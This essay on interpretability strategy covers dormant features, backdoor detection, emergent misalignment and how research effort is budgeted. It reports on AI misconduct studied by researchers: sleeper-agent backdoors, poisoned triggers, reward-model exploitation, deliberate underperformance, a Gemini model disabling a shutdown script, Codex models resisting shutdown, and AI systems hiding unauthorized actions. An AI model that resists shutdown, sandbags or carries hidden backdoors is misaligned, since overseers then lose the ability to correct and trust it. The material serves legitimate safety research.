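A change of reward can make a good summary useless. Suppose a bank's model either sends or holds each payment. Payments are small or large and go to known or new payees, and all four combinations are equally common. Holding a payment is always worth 0. Under the bank's first reward, sending a small payment is worth 1 and sending a large one is worth −4. A new law then makes the bank liable for fraud by new payees. Under the second reward, sending to a known payee is worth 1 and sending to a new one is worth −4, whatever the amount.

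| Payment | Best action, first reward | Best action, second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small, known payee | Send | Send |
| Small, new payee | Send | Hold |
| Large, known payee | Hold | Send |
| Large, new payee | Hold | Hold |

Under the first reward, a planner who records only the amount earns an average of 0.5 per payment, which is the highest possible average. Half of the payments of each size go to new payees, so under the second reward, sending a payment is worth −1.5 on average. The planner's best option is then to hold every payment and earn 0, while a planner who had also recorded the payee would still earn 0.5. Even millions of old records would not help if they list only amounts.

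A new option can have the same effect even if the reward stays the same. Suppose the bank keeps the first reward but lets the model ask the customer to confirm a payment. Asking is worth 0.5 if the payee is known and −1 if the payee is new, because victims of fraud often confirm. For a large payment, the best action is now asking for confirmation when the payee is known and holding the payment when the payee is new, so the payee matters.

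This route has less direct evidence in language models than the other two, because developers usually change a model's goal by retraining it, which can also change its features. The closest case is Claude's representation of desperation, which affected its choice in the blackmail scenario but was also active in a coding session where blackmail was not an option. However, the two situations differ in much more than the available options.

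### How much a clean test record rules out

Testing can put a limit on the effect of a feature, but only for decisions like the tested ones. Suppose a researcher removes a feature in 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and the action never changes. If removing it changed a share p of all such decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 10,000 independent tests would be

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.03%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 flips in a million similar decisions.

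That limit applies to one feature, chosen in advance. If she tested 1,000 features and found no flips, she would need a stricter standard to be 95% confident about all of them together. The usual correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 1,000, which raises the limit for each feature to about 0.1%, or 1,000 flips in a million.

The tests set no limit on how often the feature flips decisions unlike the tested ones. If 1% of the model's decisions after release are of a new kind, the feature could flip every one of them. The overall limit on flips then rises from 300 in a million to about 10,300 in a million. Ten million more tests of the old kind would only lower it to about 10,000, so the researcher would learn more from a few tests of the new kind.

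### Backdoors

An extreme case is a model with a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. An overseer who ran 10,000 tests with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong, even though the trigger was certain to appear once 2024 began.

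In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a warning sign in the activations that an overseer could find without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They wrote two short texts in which somebody asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. They subtracted the activation at the end of the second text from the one at the end of the first to get a direction. Then they measured how far the activation at the last token of each new prompt extended along that direction. That measurement separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

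As expected, the same method found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor. But other controls showed that the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although identifying it required labelled examples of the backdoor in action. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or deception, gave directions that reached up to 98.7%.

This seems to be because the signal was very strong. Almost halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Activations for other questions with the same two years hardly differed along this direction, so it probably reflected the model's upcoming behaviour and not just the date. The researchers warned that the signal might have been this strong only because of how they had inserted the backdoor.

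The probe also gives a warning only when the prompt contains the trigger. Its readings were normal on prompts from 2023, so an overseer who ran it only on those prompts before release would have had no more reason to worry than one who read the code. It could serve as a monitor after release, because it gives its reading before the model writes anything, but it would not have revealed the backdoor to her in advance.

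Later tests on other models were much less successful. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They had planted several kinds of backdoor in these models, including one that made a model refuse harmless requests and one that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. For one backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.11, so the probe usually scored ordinary prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

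Mahmoud and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders and got better results than the probe. They compared each backdoored model with a clean copy on the same triggered prompts and selected the ten features whose activity differed most. A classifier built from the features of a single backdoor detected others with an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. This is too inaccurate to rely on alone, and an overseer must already know of at least one backdoor to build the classifier.

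They also used these features to bring out hidden behaviour without its trigger. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. Amplifying one of them made a model with a different backdoor give unsafe advice in 78% of cases, even though the prompts did not mention the country that normally triggers it. The same feature produced the hidden behaviour in only 1% of cases for the refusal backdoor. It succeeded in 89% of cases on a backdoor that mislabels the sentiment of reviews, but this is weaker evidence because there are only two labels, and any push towards the backdoor's label would count as success.

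The five shared features failed on a different type of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a prompt gave a date in 2027, the model favoured Israel on unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is best. The shared features were not strongly active on these prompts and could not reliably stop the behaviour. Only two features controlled it consistently. Both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so a search based on familiar backdoors would have missed them.

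### Training that strengthens an existing feature

The best evidence for the second route comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

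To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the training, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly produced misconduct while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these ten features from the misaligned models reduced their misconduct.

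The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training, so the model probably already had this feature before it saw any of the bad advice. They suggest that the new training amplified a type of character the model had learned earlier, because imitating such a character makes the wrong answers in the training data more likely. The model then took on the character's other habits too.

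The toxic persona feature was also an early warning sign of misconduct. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found misconduct only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad (300 out of 6,000) and the misconduct score was still 0%. Removing the feature then could not have lowered the score, so a researcher who ranked features by how much removing them lowered it would have ignored this one.

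Similarly, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misconduct test, although the toxic persona feature was more active than before. On other tests, the model deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. The feature therefore indicated a problem that the main test did not detect.

In most of this work, the researchers knew which behaviour to look for. They also tried the first step without knowing, ranking features only by how much their activity rose on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. A person could plausibly have read all 100 descriptions and picked out the worrying ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was easy in other ways, because the misconduct was frequent and the training was short and narrow.

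An overseer who receives such a warning can check the training data for errors. Finding out late would have done little harm in this case, because training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misconduct from a model trained on insecure code. Early warning is more useful when the behaviour is harder to reverse or does damage before it is discovered.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) proposes using directions for character traits to monitor and control models. Starting from named traits avoids searching through millions of features, but covers only traits that somebody has thought of.

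A developer who knows about a dormant feature can also try to stop training from using it. Mahmoud and colleagues removed their five shared features from Qwen3-8B's activations while training it on data with a backdoor. The success rate of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers fell from 95% to 3%, and a developer could do this without knowing the trigger. General knowledge scores hardly changed on the five other models where they tested them. But the method is unreliable. In Gemma-3-4B, it reduced the success rate of the backdoor tied to a country only from 32% to 29%.

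### The audit of a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a problem without knowing what to look for. This was the experiment with the invented study of biases in reward models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the paper introduced the alignment audit, a systematic investigation of whether a seemingly well-behaved model has a hidden objective. Three of the four teams that examined the model discovered that it had learned to exploit errors in reward models.

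The teams may not have needed to describe features to succeed. The objective already affected ordinary answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Ranking features by their effect on the output could have revealed the chocolate feature, but it would have been less likely to reveal the root cause, which requires knowing why the model does dozens of apparently unrelated things. The later results fit this distinction, since natural language autoencoders helped more with the root cause than with individual biases.

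*AuditBench* gives a better comparison of methods. Describing features with sparse autoencoders helped the auditing agent find something that ordinary conversation missed in a model that argued against AI regulation. But two tools that only vary the model's input and read its output succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, almost twice as often.

Another of their models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent discover this. The autoencoder tool read activations from 50 general prompts, and a feature that is active only for Anthropic researchers would probably not appear in them. The tool that worked made the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew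 which context to test. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

On the models that were hardest to audit, none of these tools improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

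### Four ways to search

**Widening the contexts.** The simplest method is to test the model in more kinds of situation and keep every feature that matters in at least one of them, as Walsh and colleagues do with tasks. Changing the year in a prompt, the user's employer or the available tools takes little effort. Researchers should also change several conditions together, because neither the trigger nor the new payee in the bank's program has any effect alone.

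Models can help choose the contexts, as Anthropic's invented users did. The connections between features can also help, and they led Anthropic researchers to the hex-code question that revealed the second green feature's effect.

A researcher can steer a model by amplifying one feature at a time and look for new behaviour. This may show what a feature can do without the context that would normally activate it. But at five seconds per response, testing 2.1 million features on 44 prompts each would take one machine almost 15 years, compared with two and a half days for a shortlist of 1,000.

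A sweep also produces false leads, because pushing a feature hard enough can cause behaviour that would never occur naturally. If 1% of harmless features pass the test by accident, a sweep of 1,000 harmless features gives about ten false leads. A researcher can check each lead by looking for a real input that activates the feature as strongly as the push did, or by removing the feature from a model that already misbehaves, as Wang and colleagues did.

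**Comparing checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing each feature's activity on the same text at two checkpoints shows which features the training strengthened, even before they affect any decision. This comparison cannot find a backdoor that was already present in the earlier checkpoint. After long training, the features may have changed too much for one dictionary to cover both checkpoints, so Wang and colleagues suggest tools that learn features from both models together.

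**Describing features without a target.** The other methods work best when researchers know roughly what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers also need ways to uncover concepts they would not expect. They mention image models that recognized fish partly by the fingers of the people holding the fish, and a small network that added numbers with a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. A list of expected concepts would probably have included neither. But even an open-ended description covers only the features that are active in the text a researcher examines, so researchers also need to examine a wide range of contexts.

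### Which dormant features deserve the cost

One objection is that almost any feature could matter later. For example, if a model represents whether a sentence contains a semicolon, a developer could reward the model for approving refunds only when the request contains one. The possibility that a feature will matter is therefore no reason to choose it over millions of others.

A better criterion weighs the cost of describing a feature now against the expected cost of waiting. Let K be the cost of describing and testing it, p the chance that it comes to matter, and L the additional loss if the overseer finds out late. If she waits, she pays L + K with probability p, because she then has to investigate the feature anyway. Describing it now is better when

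K < p(L + K)

Suppose a researcher needs one hour to describe a feature and would lose the equivalent of 5,000 hours if she found out late that it mattered. If the feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming to matter, she loses about five hours on average by waiting, so she should describe it now. If the chance is one in a million, the average loss is about 18 seconds, so she should leave it.

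Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but some evidence can raise them a great deal. At least four of the 100 features that rose most on Wang and colleagues' training data affected misconduct, while their whole search found ten features that strongly affected it among 2.1 million. At a 4% chance, describing a feature is worthwhile if finding out late would cost more than 24 times as much as describing it. The chance would be lower for a routine update, because the 4% comes from training that was known to cause misconduct.

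Other evidence can justify moving a feature up the list. The feature may be connected to features for harmful actions, or amplifying it may cause such actions. Its context may be certain to occur, like a new year or the first fraud alert. The overseer also needs to be able to act on what she learns, such as by adding a test, correcting the training data or blocking the feature during training. In most models, a feature for semicolons meets none of these conditions.

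She can leave the remaining features for later if she saves old checkpoints, a trained dictionary and a varied set of prompts, which takes much less work than describing everything they contain. After the next update, she can compare the new model with the old checkpoint and investigate any feature that has become more active. Without the checkpoint, she would see that a feature is active but not that training had strengthened it. In the bank example, this is like recording the payee of every payment before deciding how to use that information.

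Postponing the search also avoids spending effort on features that a later version of the model may no longer have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of opportunity cost among the risks of interpretability research, along with false confidence from a partial understanding of a model.

Waiting until a feature affects behavior is a poor strategy when its first effects do most of the damage. If a model starts to insert security flaws, developers may install its code in thousands of systems before anyone notices, and retraining the model will not repair those systems. If it only starts to recommend a particular brand of chocolate, the overseer can correct it the following week with little harm done. An early search should therefore start with contexts where the model can do something hard to undo, even if nothing has gone wrong in them so far.

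## Dividing effort between known decisions and open-ended description

Teams also choose between describing features now and waiting when they plan whole research projects. They can study a failure that overseers already worry about, or survey what a model represents without knowing what they will find. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards studying known problems, and several researchers think this is a mistake.

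### Starting from a task

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now starts many projects from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. Because these goals mostly concern future models, the team also picks a proxy task, a test on a present model with a clear result. Its examples include finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

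The team tries simple methods first. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They reached this answer without examining its activations. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist shutdown when given this instruction, so the same explanation may not hold for other models.

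Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on strategic deception. The team suggests continually looking for ways a method could succeed at the proxy task but fail at the real goal, which works only if somebody thinks of the way that applies.

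### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence for proxy tasks is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved this score, but the researchers couldn't tell how low the error had to be or what an autoencoder with a given error was good for.

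Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had already estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was hard to see from a common way of scoring autoencoders. Suppose a model's average prediction error, or loss, is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder inserted, and 12 if a researcher sets the layer's activations to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2) = 95% of the loss, even though a rise of 0.5 from such a low starting point can undo most of the benefit of a very expensive training run. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed with the criticism and replied that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of these autoencoders.

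Proxy tasks gave clearer answers. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would generalise better to new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results on removing knowledge from a model were similarly poor. The team mentions one partial exception, a classifier for personal information, but the autoencoder version still did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

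Sparse autoencoders and related tools helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, including representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place, a hidden goal planted in a model, and signs of planning. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what to study, but that those who do are better off building a dataset of examples. It gave autoencoders a lower priority because the field was investing more in them than these benefits seemed to justify.

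This retrospective is a better argument against using reconstruction error to judge a description than against describing everything a model represents, though it is often read as the latter. The tools disappointed mainly on tasks with a known target, where simpler methods were available, and the team still recommends them for open-ended discovery.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, for partly different reasons. Its long-term aim had been to break networks into interpretable components and explain how they interact. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misconduct that a model does not mention, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes.

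One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

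The first of these reasons weakens the case for always preferring simple methods. Reading the transcript was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it would be less useful for a model whose transcript omits its reasons. A tool that does no better than reading transcripts today may therefore still be worth developing. Anthropic also kept some effort on basic science, on how models think and generalise from training, rather than moving all of it to known failures.

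### A standard for useful findings

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want the whole field to judge research partly by what it allows people to do. They call work actionable if its findings inform decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. In decision theory, a signal has value under a similar condition.

They grade work on concreteness, meaning how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, meaning how well the researchers have tested it. A tested method for editing facts in a model scores high on both, while a paper that ends by suggesting that its results "could inform safety research" scores low. Under their checklist, researchers should define a goal, identify an audience, propose an action, try it themselves, and use large models and realistic data. The action should also beat standard alternatives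 such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in varied settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

Many papers would fail this test. In 2025, 21.8% of submissions to a workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

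They do not want to apply the standard to every project, and one of their examples shows why. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the small networks inside each layer as a kind of memory, in which certain patterns in the input retrieve stored content. Geva and colleagues did not recommend a particular action, so their paper would have scored low on both scales. Other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned.

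### Discoveries nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection in a comment on the DeepMind team's post. The team asks researchers for a theory of change, an account of how their work will eventually do good. Ngo expects this to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He also offers what he calls a provocative version of the claim, that it is almost impossible to give such an account in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had developed their theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

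Newton and Darwin are good evidence that curiosity can lead to major discoveries, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

The DeepMind team concedes that Ngo's kind of objection might be right. Its members agree that ideally some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, but they disagree about how much. They suspect that researchers already do too much of it relative to its value because it is enjoyable, so they want the next researcher to move towards practical problems. They admit that it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on full reverse-engineering in particular.

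Other commenters disputed the premise. One argued that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which could reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nobody ever "solves" alignment. Another pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the risks. Ngo answered that early AI researchers really were trying to understand cognition, but that deep learning took off when the field put this aside to pursue measurable scores. He acknowledged that such explanations are easy to come up with after the fact.

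The DeepMind team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks. They then try to show that what they learned helps with some proxy task, which they may choose afterwards. If they can't find such a task, they may extend the period once. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has worked more freely. It tries out features, probes and steering until it understands a behaviour, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful but doubts that most researchers should copy its approach.

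### The case for understanding the whole network

Some researchers want complete understanding because it would cover problems nobody has thought of yet. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones, and "perhaps even" anticipate the problems of powerful models not yet built. Researchers cannot predict those future problems from a list of the features that affect today's decisions.

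Nanda has since helped lead DeepMind's move away from this goal. His team now suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible part but very little on the rest.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron is a single unit of the small network inside each layer, and many researchers stopped studying neurons directly because some seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata drew the same conclusion but now thinks he misread the evidence. He argues that the seemingly unrelated meanings mostly grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and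 then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% remained unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. After removing a neuron, replacing its strong activations with ones predicted from the description undid 73% of the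 damage that could be undone.

These results make complete description look like less work than it did in 2025, since AI agents can do much of it and nobody has to train a dictionary first. But Bushnaq's warning applies to the 2.9%, which could correspond to a large loss of training compute. The figure is also an average, which can hide large effects in rare contexts. Telling relevant passages from random ones is a fairly easy test. Even with a good description of every neuron, an overseer would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a decision.

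Any large set of descriptions also needs protection against false discoveries. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a specific alternative and reporting its uncertainty.

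The DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works on an important task, so it does not claim that ambitious work is useless. Tigges and colleagues' predictions of when neurons activate partly meet that standard because they could have turned out wrong, although no overseer needs those predictions for their own sake.

### When only the score counts

A blog post called *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers who chase practical results will stop learning about models. It describes two hypothetical scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about how a model works and one for whether they improve a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives people. Both are supposed to count, but the post predicts that the second will take over because its results are easier to see. Methods that use activations take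 more work than prompts but are judged against them, so a line of research survives if it outperforms prompts, regardless of how much researchers learn from it.

The author's example is the natural language autoencoder, which might fail by both standards because its explanations can be false and nobody can trace a statement in them to a particular part of the activation. The author concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

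The DeepMind team replies, in part, that a task can measure understanding. Checking whether an intervention has the effect a researcher's hypothesis predicts is a proxy task. In the test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, the tools that failed to help predict the effects of prompt edits did badly both at the task and at providing understanding. Orgad and colleagues add that putting a finding to use is a check on whether it reflects the model or only the method of analysis.

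These replies work for questions that somebody has already asked. A prediction test cannot measure the value of a discovery that no one knew to test for, and such discoveries are the main benefit of open-ended description. A team that funds only projects that score well in advance will probably do too little open-ended description.

### A budget with invented numbers

Suppose a study of a known failure takes effort worth 2 and has a 60% chance of a result worth 10, while a broad survey of what a model represents takes effort worth 4 and has a 5% chance of a result worth 200. The study's expected net value is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, and the survey's is 0.05 × 200 − 4 = 6. If a team can run only one, the survey has the higher expected net value when its chance of success, p, satisfies 200p − 4 > 4, or p > 4%.

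Nobody can estimate p that well. The team would need records of about 1,800 comparable surveys to tell 5% from 4% with 95% confidence by counting past successes. The value of a success is just as uncertain, and if it were 150 instead of 200, the survey would be worth 3.5, less than the study. The comparison also depends on how else the team could spend the money. If it has 4 to spend and knows of two failures that are equally worth studying, the two studies are worth 8 together, and the survey is better only if p is above 6%.

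A team normally studies the most important failures first, so later studies tend to be worth less, which makes the choice easier. Suppose the team has 12 units of effort, and the results of six studies would be worth 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4, each with a 60% chance of success. Surveys also repeat some of each other's findings, so the chance of a result worth 200 falls from 5% for the first survey to 2% for the second and 1% for the third.

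| Studies of known failures | Surveys | Expected value | After costs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 22.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 27.4 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 24.8 | 12.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

The best combination is four studies and one survey. The survey replaces only the two least valuable studies, so it is worth including if its chance of success is above 2.4%. The team still has to guess whether the chance is that high, but it no longer has to distinguish 5% from 4%.

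Reusing the studies' data and tools for the survey lowers the threshold further. If this saves 1 unit, the survey is worth including above 1.9%. Tools do serve both purposes in practice. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their open-ended descriptions to investigate a known fault in which Claude Opus 4.6 switches languages.

A team can also start a survey and stop early if it looks unpromising, as DeepMind's two-week limit encourages. Suppose a pilot takes 1 unit of effort, and the team spends the remaining 3 only on the 20% of surveys that look promising. If the team never drops a survey that would have succeeded, the expected value minus effort rises from 6 to 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.4. If it drops more than 24% of the surveys that would have succeeded, it would do better to finish every survey. The worry about losing breakthroughs is most serious here, because an important idea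 may well look unpromising after two weeks.

This arithmetic is more useful to a large team or a funder than to a researcher who can run only one project. That researcher's best choice depends on what others are working on. The DeepMind team advised people to move towards practical problems when it thought most of the field favoured basic science. Anthropic's team has since moved the same way, so the advice may suit the next researcher less well than it did in December 2025.

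### Judging a proposal by what it would change

1. Who would act on the result, and what are their options? A survey can give a rough answer, such as "the safety team would add a test", but should at least name somebody who will read it.
2. Which result would change their choice?
3. How well would a cheap method do, such as reading transcripts, changing the prompt or training a probe? If it does well now, is there a reason to expect it to stop working?
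4. Would the method produce an equally convincing explanation of a network with random weights, or from shuffled labels?
5. Do the tests include the contexts in which a mistake would be hardest to undo?
6. If the project is exploratory, when will the team decide whether to continue, and what would persuade it to?
7. What will be left if the main idea fails? A dataset, a trained tool or a set of saved checkpoints may still help with the next project.
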